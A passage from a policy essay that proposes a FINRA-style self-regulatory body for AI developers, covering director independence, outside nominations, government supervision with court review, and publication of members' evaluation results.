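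Outside directors help only if they are independent of the developers. A director should not own shares in a developer, and should not work for one or sit on the board of a related foundation, or have done so in the past few years. Under this rule, Paul Christiano, as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, could give the planned Standards Authority technical advice but could not vote on whether OpenAI had complied.

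FINRA's board appoints its own public governors, so it may keep choosing people it finds agreeable. An AI scheme could let universities, consumer groups and public agencies nominate some of its outside directors. Even a well-designed board does not guarantee competent inspection. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud, although much of it took place in an advisory business outside their authority.

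A government agency could supervise an AI scheme as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, publishing most proposed rules for comment before deciding on them. But governments can abuse such power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in June's testing order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was already suing over the Department of Defense's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The agency should therefore have to give written reasons for rejecting a rule, and developers should be able to challenge its decision in court.

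Publication makes the other safeguards easier to enforce. FINRA publishes disciplinary decisions and lets anyone look up a broker's record. An AI scheme should publish each member's results on the five measures, each member's share of the budget, the votes on new rules, and the board's reasons whenever it overrules an evaluator. It can do this without revealing how a model works or the details of a confidential incident.

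A voluntary AI scheme needs customers, investors and legislators to see which members are falling short, because it has no government regulator behind it. Members may point out that the nuclear industry's inspectors kept their grades from the public and still earned the industry's respect, but those inspectors could take their concerns to a regulator that could close a plant.
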